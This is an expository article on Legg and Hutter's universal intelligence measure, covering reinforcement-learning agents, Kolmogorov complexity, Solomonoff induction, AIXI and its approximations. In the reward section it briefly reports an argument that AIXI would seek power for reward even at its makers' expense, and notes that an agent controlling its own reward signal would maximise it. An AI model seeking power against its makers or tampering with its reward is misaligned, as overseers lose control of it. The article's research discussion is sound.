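# Legg–Hutter universal intelligence as a goal-independent definition of intelligence

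## Agents, environments, rewards and the length of programs

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how intelligent an agent is, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a computer program. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in full in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." Their formal measure, written Υ (upsilon), adds up the reward an agent can expect to earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones. The definition names no particular goal, such as winning at chess, staying alive or making money. Each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, and the agent has to find out what that rule is.

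### Taking turns

A goal-independent measure of intelligence needs a description of agents general enough to cover a dog, a chess program and a person at a keyboard. Legg and Hutter took theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from trial and reward. The agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, the environment sends a new observation and reward, and so on. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\ldots$.

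An agent, written π and sometimes called a policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, so it includes the rule for handing out rewards. Legg and Hutter put no limit on what goes on inside the agent, which could be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e or a human pushing buttons.

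Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal to the agent. They considered building the goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require more language than a dog or a cat has. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it with food, and the reward signal is the general form of their solution. The drawback, which researchers on animal intelligence know well, is that such a test does not separate working out what the task is from being good at it, so a low score could come from a failure at either.

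Legg and Hutter give the Two Coins Game as an example. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 (a dollar) or 0. Fair coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing 1 earns an average of 0.5 per round, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 earns 0.25. No strategy averages more than 0.5.

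If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability *p*, two heads come up with probability *p*² and exactly one head with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so 2 becomes the better guess once *p* passes 2/3. At *p* = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.64 and 0.32. A player who keeps count will notice this and switch to guessing 2, but the agent "always guess 1" will not, because it ignores the history, including its rewards. It still plays the fair game perfectly, since only the rewards an agent earns count in the framework.

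### Adding up reward

An agent's value in an environment, $V^\pi_\mu$, is its expected total reward there, meaning the probability-weighted average over all possible histories. The total is harder to define than the expectation. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Which agent did better depends on how much distant rewards count, and if the game never ends, both totals grow without limit and can't be used to compare the agents.

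The usual remedy is discounting. Pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward *i* steps ahead by γ to the power *i*:

$$V_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]}{\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots}$$

**E** is the expected value, and dividing by the sum of the discounts keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 ten steps away and just over 0.004 a hundred steps away. An agent that maximises this sum will hardly plan more than 20 steps ahead, since its horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ). The objection to this discount here is that any horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. Every choice of γ would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter also considered a discount of 1/*i*², under which an agent looks ahead in proportion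 to its age, as they suspect people do.

They settled on something blunter: admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The sum then needs no discount, and

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1.$$

The Two Coins Game as described breaks this condition because it pays a dollar a win for ever. It meets the condition if a correct guess in round *k* earns $2^{-k}$, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and always guessing 1 then has a value of ½ with fair coins. But only 1/1,024 of the reward is left after ten rounds, so a player who needs that long to spot a bias has almost nothing to gain by it. Another version that meets the condition gives 1/1,000 for each correct guess in the first 1,000 rounds and nothing afterwards, so a player has time to benefit from learning. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, a player who switches from guessing 1 to guessing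 2 after 20 rounds can expect a total of about 0.63, compared with 0.32 for one who never switches.

So the environments now determine how early reward is weighed against late reward, instead of the value formula. Some later writers put the discount back into the formula. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for example, does this to make clear that the sum converges.

### Simplicity as program length

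Legg and Hutter combine an agent's values in infinitely many environments by giving each environment a weight based on the length of the shortest program that describes it.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He argued that machines of this type can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other one, provided that its input includes a description of the machine to imitate. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be a fair everyday equivalent, and the input is its program. Legg and Hutter fix one universal machine, *U*, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x* is then the length in bits, ℓ(*p*), of the shortest program *p* that makes the reference machine print *x*:

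$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

A one-line loop can print a string of 10,000 ones, and most of what the loop needs is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). By contrast, a string recording 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ strings of this length and fewer than $2^{9{,}990}$ programs shorter than 9,990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look as disordered as the coin tosses, but a short program produces them, so their complexity is low.

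No program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be too, which is a contradiction. A computer can approach *K* from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but it can't in general determine whether a still shorter one exists.

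Legg and Hutter extend complexity from strings to environments by numbering all the computable environments in a list and defining the complexity of an environment, *K*(μ), as the complexity of its number. An environment is computable if a program can compute the probabilities of its outcomes, even if no program can predict the outcomes themselves. The Two Coins Game is on the list because a fair coin's rule, "heads with probability one half", is easy to compute. The weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of program length halves it. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 30-bit program has about a thousandth of that.

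These weights add up to no more than 1 because, on the reference machine, no valid program may be the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 as an example of a set with this property. Half of all infinite bit sequences begin with 0, a quarter with 10, and an eighth each with 110 and 111. No sequence is counted under two codewords, so the shares cannot add up to more than 1, and here they add up to exactly 1. The same reasoning holds for infinitely many programs, and the result is Kraft's inequality.

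The weights behave much like probabilities, so they can also serve as beliefs. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can start with a weight on each candidate, and these starting weights are its prior. After every observation, it does a Bayesian update: it multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the Two Coins Game, an agent might start with equal weights on fair coins and on coins that land heads 80% of the time. After one round in which both coins land heads, the weights are about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent that updates this way from a prior of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ over all computable environments, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, is in essence AIXI, Hutter's incomputable ideal agent.

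### What the choice of machine can change

All of this depends on the reference machine, which the theory doesn't specify. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. Let *U* and *U′* be two universal machines. Since *U′* is universal, it can run an interpreter, a program of some length *c* bits that makes it imitate *U*. Any program for *U*, with the interpreter in front of it, runs on *U′* and gives the same output. The complexity of every string is therefore at most *c* bits higher on *U′* than on *U*. The same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter. Legg and Hutter conclude that *K* is nearly independent of the machine, and that the constant will be small for reasonable machines.

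Even a 10-bit interpreter allows the weight of an environment to change by a factor of up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If both interpreters are 10 bits long, one environment may gain by that factor while another loses by it, which shifts their relative weight by a factor of about a million. Ten bits is also optimistic. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote a 1965 remark by Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, who supposed that reasonable machines would give estimates within "hundreds of bits" of one another. He thought this close enough to make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique, and for a long novel it surely is. For weights, however, a difference of 100 bits means a factor of about $10^{30}$.

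Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory of Kolmogorov complexity is about what happens as strings grow longer, and that a statement giving one string a definite complexity is "not very meaningful". This fits poorly with a measure of intelligence that gets most of its total from environments with short programs, where the constant that depends on the choice of universal machine may be as large as the complexity itself.

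### Reward, utility and final goals

Rewards, utility functions and final goals are different things, though people confuse them in everyday talk. A reward is a number that the environment sends to the agent. A utility function is a rule that scores whole histories or outcomes, whether or not the agent receives any reward. A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake.

Suppose a player of the Two Coins Game has a utility function that is highest when it has guessed 0, 1 and 2 equally often. It can achieve its goal completely by guessing them in rotation, but with fair coins it averages only a third of a dollar a round, less than the half-dollar it would earn by always guessing 1. Another player might play expertly to earn the bus fare home. This player maximises reward, but its final goal is to get home, or perhaps to see whoever is there. An agent that always guesses 1 earns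 just as much and has no goal in any ordinary sense, so high reward is poor evidence of what an agent's goal is.

Reward is also the narrower idea mathematically. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) lets a utility function assign a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history, and AIXI is the special case in which that number comes from the reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also note that AIXI in its original form models only agents that maximise an external reward, and they extend it to a wide class of utility functions over histories. They are motivated partly by an argument that AIXI would seek power as a means to reward, even at its makers' expense, whatever reward they chose.

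Some researchers doubt that the gap matters much. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this precise by treating a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and gives assumptions under which a reward can represent it. Wyeth and Hutter note that such results typically assume that the next step depends only on the present state, an assumption that fails when the whole history may matter.

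Legg and Hutter wrote that the agent's goal is fixed in one sense, since it is always to get reward, but flexible in a broader sense, because the environment decides what brings reward. A dog that only ever wants treats can likewise learn many tricks. They also conceded that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Pain from a hot stove arises inside the person, so a more accurate model would put a separate goal system between agent and environment. The agent could not have full control of the reward signal, because a perfect agent would then always give itself the maximum. For their purposes, it was enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment. As a result, Υ has no term for an agent's own utility function and counts only the reward the agent receives.

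## 1964–2005: From universal prediction to AIXI

AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory covers the choices of an agent that knows the probability of each outcome. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which he began to publish in 1964, provides these probabilities when they are unknown.

### Predicting with every program at once

In Solomonoff's theory, someone reveals a sequence of bits one at a time and a predictor has to guess the next one. Imagine filling the input tape of the reference machine with the results of fair coin tosses. The tape begins with a particular program *p* with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. Solomonoff's prior for a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

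$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that anything may follow *x*. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*).

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever fits it, and so does a program that breaks the pattern at the eleventh bit, but the second needs extra instructions for the break. If those instructions take ten more bits, the unbroken pattern is about 1,000 times as likely. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter traces the ideas behind this reasoning to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, Ockham's preference for simple explanations, and Bayes' rule for revising probabilities.

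Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns any computable pattern, including random ones. Let μ be the computable rule that really generates the sequence. Every computable rule contributes to *M*, so for every string *x*

$$M(x) \ge c\cdot 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x),$$

where the constant *c* depends only on the reference machine. Whenever the forecasts of *M* and μ differ, *M* on average gives less probability than μ to the bits that actually turn up, so the ratio of *M* to μ shrinks. But the inequality sets a floor under this ratio, however long the sequence gets. The differences therefore have to die out. If you add up the expected squared differences over infinitely many rounds, the total is at most ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ), plus a constant. For a rule with a complexity of 100 bits, that is about 35.

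This also limits the number of wrong guesses. Let *E* be the number of errors that a predictor who knows μ can expect to make. Hutter showed that a predictor using *M* makes at most

$$H + \sqrt{4EH+H^2}, \qquad H \approx \ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

more errors than that. With a 100-bit rule, *H* is about 69. If the sequence follows the rule without any randomness, the informed predictor never errs and the universal one errs at most 139 times, ever. If randomness costs the informed predictor a million errors, the universal one makes at most about 16,700 more, which is less than 2%. Hutter concluded that, computation aside, "the problem of sequence prediction could be viewed as essentially solved."

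These figures leave out the constant that comes with the reference machine. On a machine that needs an extra 100 bits to describe μ, *H* doubles. The bound also holds only for computable rules, and *M* itself is not computable. Some programs print *x* and then stop, or run for ever without printing more, so *M*(*x*0) and *M*(*x*1) add up to less than *M*(*x*). A function that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure.

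### From prediction to action

In 2000, Hutter extended universal prediction to agents whose actions affect what happens next, as a chess player's move affects the opponent's reply but a forecast doesn't affect the weather. His 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gave the theory its standard form. He began with an agent that knows the true environment μ and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, which he acknowledged was ordinary decision theory. He then replaced μ, which is unknown in practice, with a mixture of all computable environments.

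Hutter described AIXI as a formal solution to the problem of "unknown goal and environment". The goal is part of the environment, because the environment includes the rule for rewards. He assumed that most, if not all, facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function. The claim that AIXI suits any goal depends on this assumption.

In Hutter's order of play the agent moves first in each round, so a history runs $a_1o_1r_1a_2o_2r_2\ldots$. In round *k*, AIXI takes the action

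$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs *q*, each a candidate environment that takes the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards seen so far, followed by the particular future under consideration. Each included program contributes a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program that gets a single past observation wrong is permanently excluded, and the others keep their weights. The weights don't need rescaling to sum to 1, because rescaling would divide every action's score by the same number.

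Every program *q* is deterministic, but the sum can still represent the Two Coins Game. A fair coin appears in it as a large family of programs, each with its own list of future tosses. Each toss eliminates half of the family by weight, which has the same effect as a Bayesian update. Hutter showed that this sum equals, within a constant factor, the universal mixture ξ, which combines all probabilistic environments μ with weights of $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

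The bracket in the middle is the total reward from the present round *k* to the final round *m*. To its left, maxes and sums alternate. Each "max" represents the agent choosing the best action available at that point, and each sum averages over the environment's possible responses, which the agent cannot choose. AIXI therefore plans what it will do after each possible response instead of committing to a fixed series of actions. Even with only two actions and two possible responses per round, looking 20 rounds ahead means evaluating about a trillion futures.

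Hutter had a much larger agent in mind, with a video camera for input and a screen for output. It would run for up to $2^{32}$ rounds, each with around $2^{65{,}536}$ possible combinations of input and output, so it would practically never encounter the same situation twice. Many learning algorithms estimate how good an action is by repeatedly returning to the same state. AIXI can't do this, and instead generalises from the short programs that fit its whole history.

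Hutter called the horizon, the number of rounds from *k* to *m*, the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. He noted that the model also depends "slightly" on the choice of universal Turing machine, but considered this an unimportant detail.

### Two environments, two actions

A mixture of two environments shows how the formula works. Suppose $\mu_1$ has a weight of 3/4 and $\mu_2$ has a weight of 1/4. Action A gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments, while action B gives 0 in $\mu_1$ and 1 in $\mu_2$. With one round to play, the expected reward is 0.4 for A and ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.25 for B, so the agent takes A.

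Now suppose that before choosing, the agent sees something that has a probability of 0.1 in $\mu_1$ and 0.9 in $\mu_2$. The weights become ¾ × 0.1 = 0.075 and ¼ × 0.9 = 0.225, or 1/4 and 3/4 after rescaling to sum to 1. A is still worth 0.4, but B is now worth 0.75, so the agent takes B by the same rule as before.

The alternation of best action and expected response matters when several rounds are left. With the original weights and no observation, taking A reveals nothing, because A gives the same reward in both environments. Taking B reveals which environment the agent is in, since a reward of 1 means $\mu_2$ and a reward of 0 means $\mu_1$. From then on the agent can get 1 a round in $\mu_2$ or 0.4 a round in $\mu_1$, which averages ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.55.

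| Rounds left | Total if the agent starts with A | Total if it starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.35 |

With three rounds left, the agent tries B even though it expects a loss in that round. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It experiments only when it calculates that the information is worth the expected loss, which can stop it from ever learning. If trying B meant losing 10 in $\mu_1$, the agent would never try it in three rounds, and if it was in $\mu_2$ it would never find out.

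### What Hutter claimed for AIXI

In 2000 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer rounds. He had no proof, and he gave two examples of why one would be hard to find.

In the first example, one action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two. Whichever action an agent chooses, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, and it doesn't know which one it is in. So no agent can come close to the best possible score in every environment.

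The other example works like a password. Exactly one of *N* actions is rewarded, and the agent can only try them one by one, so for any agent there is an environment in which it fails *N* − 1 times, or roughly $2^{K(\mu)}$. For a 20-bit password this is about a million failures, while the prediction bound for a 20-bit rule without randomness is 28 errors. The prediction bound is much lower because a predictor sees the right answer after every wrong guess, whereas a wrong password eliminates only one candidate.

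Hutter proved that the forecasts of ξ converge to those of the true environment for the actions the agent actually takes. Choosing well also requires good forecasts for the actions it doesn't take, and AIXI may have no evidence about those.

In the years up to his 2005 book, Hutter claimed proofs of three weaker properties. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It is also balanced Pareto optimal, which means that if another agent gains in some environments, its losses elsewhere are at least as great once both are multiplied by the environments' weights. These two proofs are short. An agent's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, and AIXI by definition has the highest such sum. An agent that matched AIXI everywhere and beat it somewhere would have a higher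 sum, because every weight is positive, so no such agent can exist.

Neither proof depends on simple environments getting more weight, and both would work with any other positive weights. The properties therefore help little in judging whether the weights are good. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

The third property concerns convergence. Hutter called an agent self-optimising for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in each of them over time. He proved that if any agent is self-optimising for a class, then so is the agent that maximises reward under a mixture of that class. Such an agent may exist for a class in which agents can always recover from their mistakes. No agent is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, because it includes both heaven-and-hell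 environments, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI itself.

Hutter also proposed an "intelligence order relation". Agent *p* is at least as intelligent as agent *p′* if, after every possible history, *p*'s expected reward under the universal mixture is at least as high as *p′*'s. AIXI ranks highest because it maximises this expected reward. The relation can leave two agents unranked, because *p* may do better after some histories and *p′* after others. Legg and Hutter's Υ came from this relation. It keeps the weighted sum but takes it only once, at the start of the agent's life, so every agent gets a single number.

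AIXI ranks highest by definition, so its rank isn't evidence that the definition is right. Hutter recognized this, writing that he firmly believed the relation captured the intuitive meaning of intelligence but that this still needed proof. He also asked how useful the relation would be for ranking agents of middling intelligence.

### The objection that AIXI is incomputable

No computer can run AIXI, because its formula sums over infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce the required output. Hutter proposed a bounded version called AIXI*tl*. In each round it runs every program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps and uses formal proofs to pick the best output. He argued that it is at least as good as any agent with the same limits on time and length. But it takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per round. For programs of up to 1,000 bits,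 or 125 bytes, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$.

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter asked how incomputable AIXI is. They proposed that a useful ideal should at least be limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit computable, because another program can guess "no", run the given program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. Solomonoff's predictor is limit computable, but AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it with an infinite horizon, is not.

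Ties are one obstacle. In the example above, A and B are both worth exactly 0.8 with two rounds left. A program that approximates the two values might get 0.799 and 0.801, then 0.8002 and 0.7999, and keep switching which action it ranks higher. It can never establish that the values are equal. The remedy is to accept an ε-optimal agent, whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the maximum, since either action is then good enough.

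The other obstacle is that the universal mixture leaks probability, because some environment programs stop producing output. Hutter's original formula for value counts only futures that never end, and the probability of continuing forever is harder to approximate than the probability of lasting another round. Leike and Hutter instead defined value one round at a time. With both changes, they obtained a limit-computable version of AIXI with an infinite horizon. They also proved that finding an ε-optimal policy is undecidable in general, so this version is still not a usable algorithm. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a limit-computable agent that explores more than AIXI and whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in the long run.

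AIXI therefore remains an ideal in a slightly weakened form, and its supporters use it this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) presented the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the class of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. Context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over all trees up to a fixed depth without handling them one at a time. MC-AIXI-CTW also replaces the full search through possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures at random and takes more samples from the promising ones.

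Veness and colleagues reported that the agent was effective on a range of toy problems, from simple games in which the player sees everything to small problems with hidden information. It starts without the rules and learns each game from its observations and rewards, so it keeps some of AIXI's generality. But it gains its speed by considering a much smaller class of environments. For example, a short program can make the next reward depend on something that happened a thousand rounds ago, but a tree that looks back only 96 bits can't represent this. Success on toy problems shows that AIXI's approach can work on a small scale, but it is weak evidence about how well an agent with a much richer class of models would do.

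### Replacing planning with prediction

Planning takes the most computation in these agents, and researchers have since tried to do without it. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which learns a model of its own behaviour as well as a model of the environment. For each action, it predicts what would follow if it then went on behaving as it usually does, and it takes the action with the best predicted result. AIXI instead works out the best possible behaviour at every later step. As Self-AIXI's choices get better, so does the behaviour it predicts for itself.

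*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, provided that it explores enough. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls some of these assumptions unjustified and shows how to avoid them by having Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. Because the agent never stops taking random actions, it only gets within a margin ε of the best value.

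Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment either. It predicts a single quantity, its return, which is the discounted reward over the next *H* rounds. It works as follows:

1. It writes past returns into its record of actions, observations and rewards, rounded to a fixed number of levels.
2. For each action available now, a Bayesian mixture of predictors estimates the return that would follow.
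3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

The return from a given round is not known until *H* rounds later. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its record only at intervals of at least *H* rounds, and uses a separate predictor for each possible starting point of the interval.

Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best value achievable from its current situation. AIXI doesn't have this property. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent can have it for ε below 1/4. The guarantee doesn't limit what the agent loses along the way, and an agent that explores at random will eventually try the action that leads to hell. After that it counts as nearly optimal, because nothing better is available.

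Unlike AIXI, AIQI has no model of the world, so it learns how well things went for the player it observed, which may be very different from how well they could go. Kim and Lee describe an environment with episodes of *H* moves. Playing move 1 every time earns a reward of 1 at the end, starting with move 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other move earns a small sure reward δ. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of a careless player who often starts with move 1 but completes the series with probability only δ/2. In this record, starting with move 1 is worth half as much as the safe alternative, so AIQI avoids it. AIXI would learn the rules of the game from the same record and then play move 1 throughout.

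Kim and Lee also compared the two approaches experimentally, using context tree weighting for both. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a three-card version of poker, and finding the goal on a 4×4 grid. Over eight runs of each, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. To keep the running time manageable, they limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 10,000 rounds, compared with 100,000 for AIQI, and to 40 simulations per move on the grid. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prediction takes less computation than planning on small tasks, but it doesn't show that AIQI ends up playing better.

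### The objection that AIXI is outside its own world

AIXI's candidate environments are all computable, or at least approximable from below by a program. AIXI is neither, so an environment that contains AIXI is not among them. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each one's environment includes the other, so the true environment is missing from both their mixtures. The convergence results no longer apply, because they require the mixture to give the true environment some weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

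AIXI would have another problem even if it were computable. Its formula treats the agent as separate from the environment, with only actions, observations and rewards passing between them. A real machine is made of the same material as its surroundings. Someone can damage it, copy it or rewrite its program, and AIXI's formula doesn't represent any of these events.

The usual way to restore the grain of truth is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite, so the oracle answers at random in such cases to avoid a contradiction. With a suitable oracle, the class of environments can include other agents that use the same oracle.

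*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by giving the agent beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with its environment. The agent predicts its next action the same way it predicts the next observation, and gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. The paper proves that, given a reflective oracle, the agent's class of universes contains the true one, so several such agents can predict one another consistently. Each agent can then take into account that the others are predicting it, and so on without end.

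The change also affects which action counts as best. A universe has a shorter description if one program describes both the agent and another player, so the prior gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents. The agent's own choice then becomes evidence about what the other player will do. Meulemans and colleagues use the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. An agent that believes with probability 0.9 that its twin will make the same choice expects 0.54 from cooperating and 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the agent instead treats the twin's choice as fixed, defecting earns more whatever the twin does.

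Philosophers disagree about which of these ways of reasoning is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to receive, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential answer is rational for embedded agents. An opponent can reply that cooperating does not change what the twin does. A proof that the agent's beliefs are consistent does not settle the dispute.

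The framework therefore solves the grain of truth problem, at least for agents with access to the oracle. The ideal agent could not exist in a physical world, because no computer can be a reflective oracle for all programs. The agent also still interacts with its universe only through a sequence of actions and observations. It can predict damage to its hardware as a change in that sequence, but the framework does not give it a body or limit its computing power.

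For ordinary agents, the objection does less harm to Υ than to AIXI. A program that plays the twin game using a copy of some computable agent is also computable, so Legg and Hutter's sum includes it as an environment with its own weight. But the copy stays the same whichever agent is tested, so a defector always earns more there than a cooperator. An agent that cooperates with its twin for the reasons Meulemans and colleagues give would lose reward under Υ by cooperating.

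## 2006–2008: Legg and Hutter's definition and its formula

Hutter had built his order relation from AIXI's own equations, so the ranking could not persuade anyone who doubted that AIXI was the ideal of intelligence. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, describes how the two of them started instead from what psychologists and AI researchers already meant by "intelligence", reduced it to one sentence, and turned that sentence into mathematics piece by piece. They published a two-page sketch in 2005, an eight-page paper in 2006 and the full article in 2007. Both approaches lead to the same ideal agent, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because much of the mathematics for the second came from the theory behind AIXI.

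### Seventy definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. Some are not very informative. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Robert Sternberg more concretely called it the skill of achieving whatever you want to attain in life, and pointed out that one person wants good grades while another wants to be a good basketball player.

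Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in existing definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

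Legg and Hutter's definition fits some of the definitions they collected better than others. The word "goal" doesn't occur in any of the 18 collective definitions, most of which are about learning, reasoning and understanding. Legg and Hutter replied that these abilities are implicit in their definition, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. This is a reasonable theory of why the abilities matter, but it goes beyond summarizing the dictionaries. They didn't claim to have found the one correct definition, but they thought some were more concise, precise and general than others, and they wanted one that would apply to any kind of system.

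Woodrow's definition leaves open whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more. Legg and Hutter saw this as a disagreement about time. An agent may solve a hard problem immediately just because it has experience, or eventually just by trying one answer after another. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. However, their formula doesn't separate the child's talent from the adult's knowledge, because whatever an agent knows at the start is part of the agent and raises its score wherever it helps.

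### What they left out

A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter agreed that these capacities help, but they treated intelligence as their effect and left the list out of their definition. A machine might succeed using capacities that humans don't have.

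A list of tests is also easy to game. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski had proposed that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all the established and validated tests of human intelligence. But a programmer could combine separate algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies into a program that might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Testers can assume that a human who does well on such questions has more general abilities too, but they can't assume this of a program.

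The definition also leaves out how the agent works inside. Ricardo Gudwin, an AI researcher, thought that judging a system's intelligence required examining its architecture and algorithms. Legg and Hutter disagreed and counted only how well the agent performs. They also left out limits on computing time and memory, which drew one of the more serious objections to their work.

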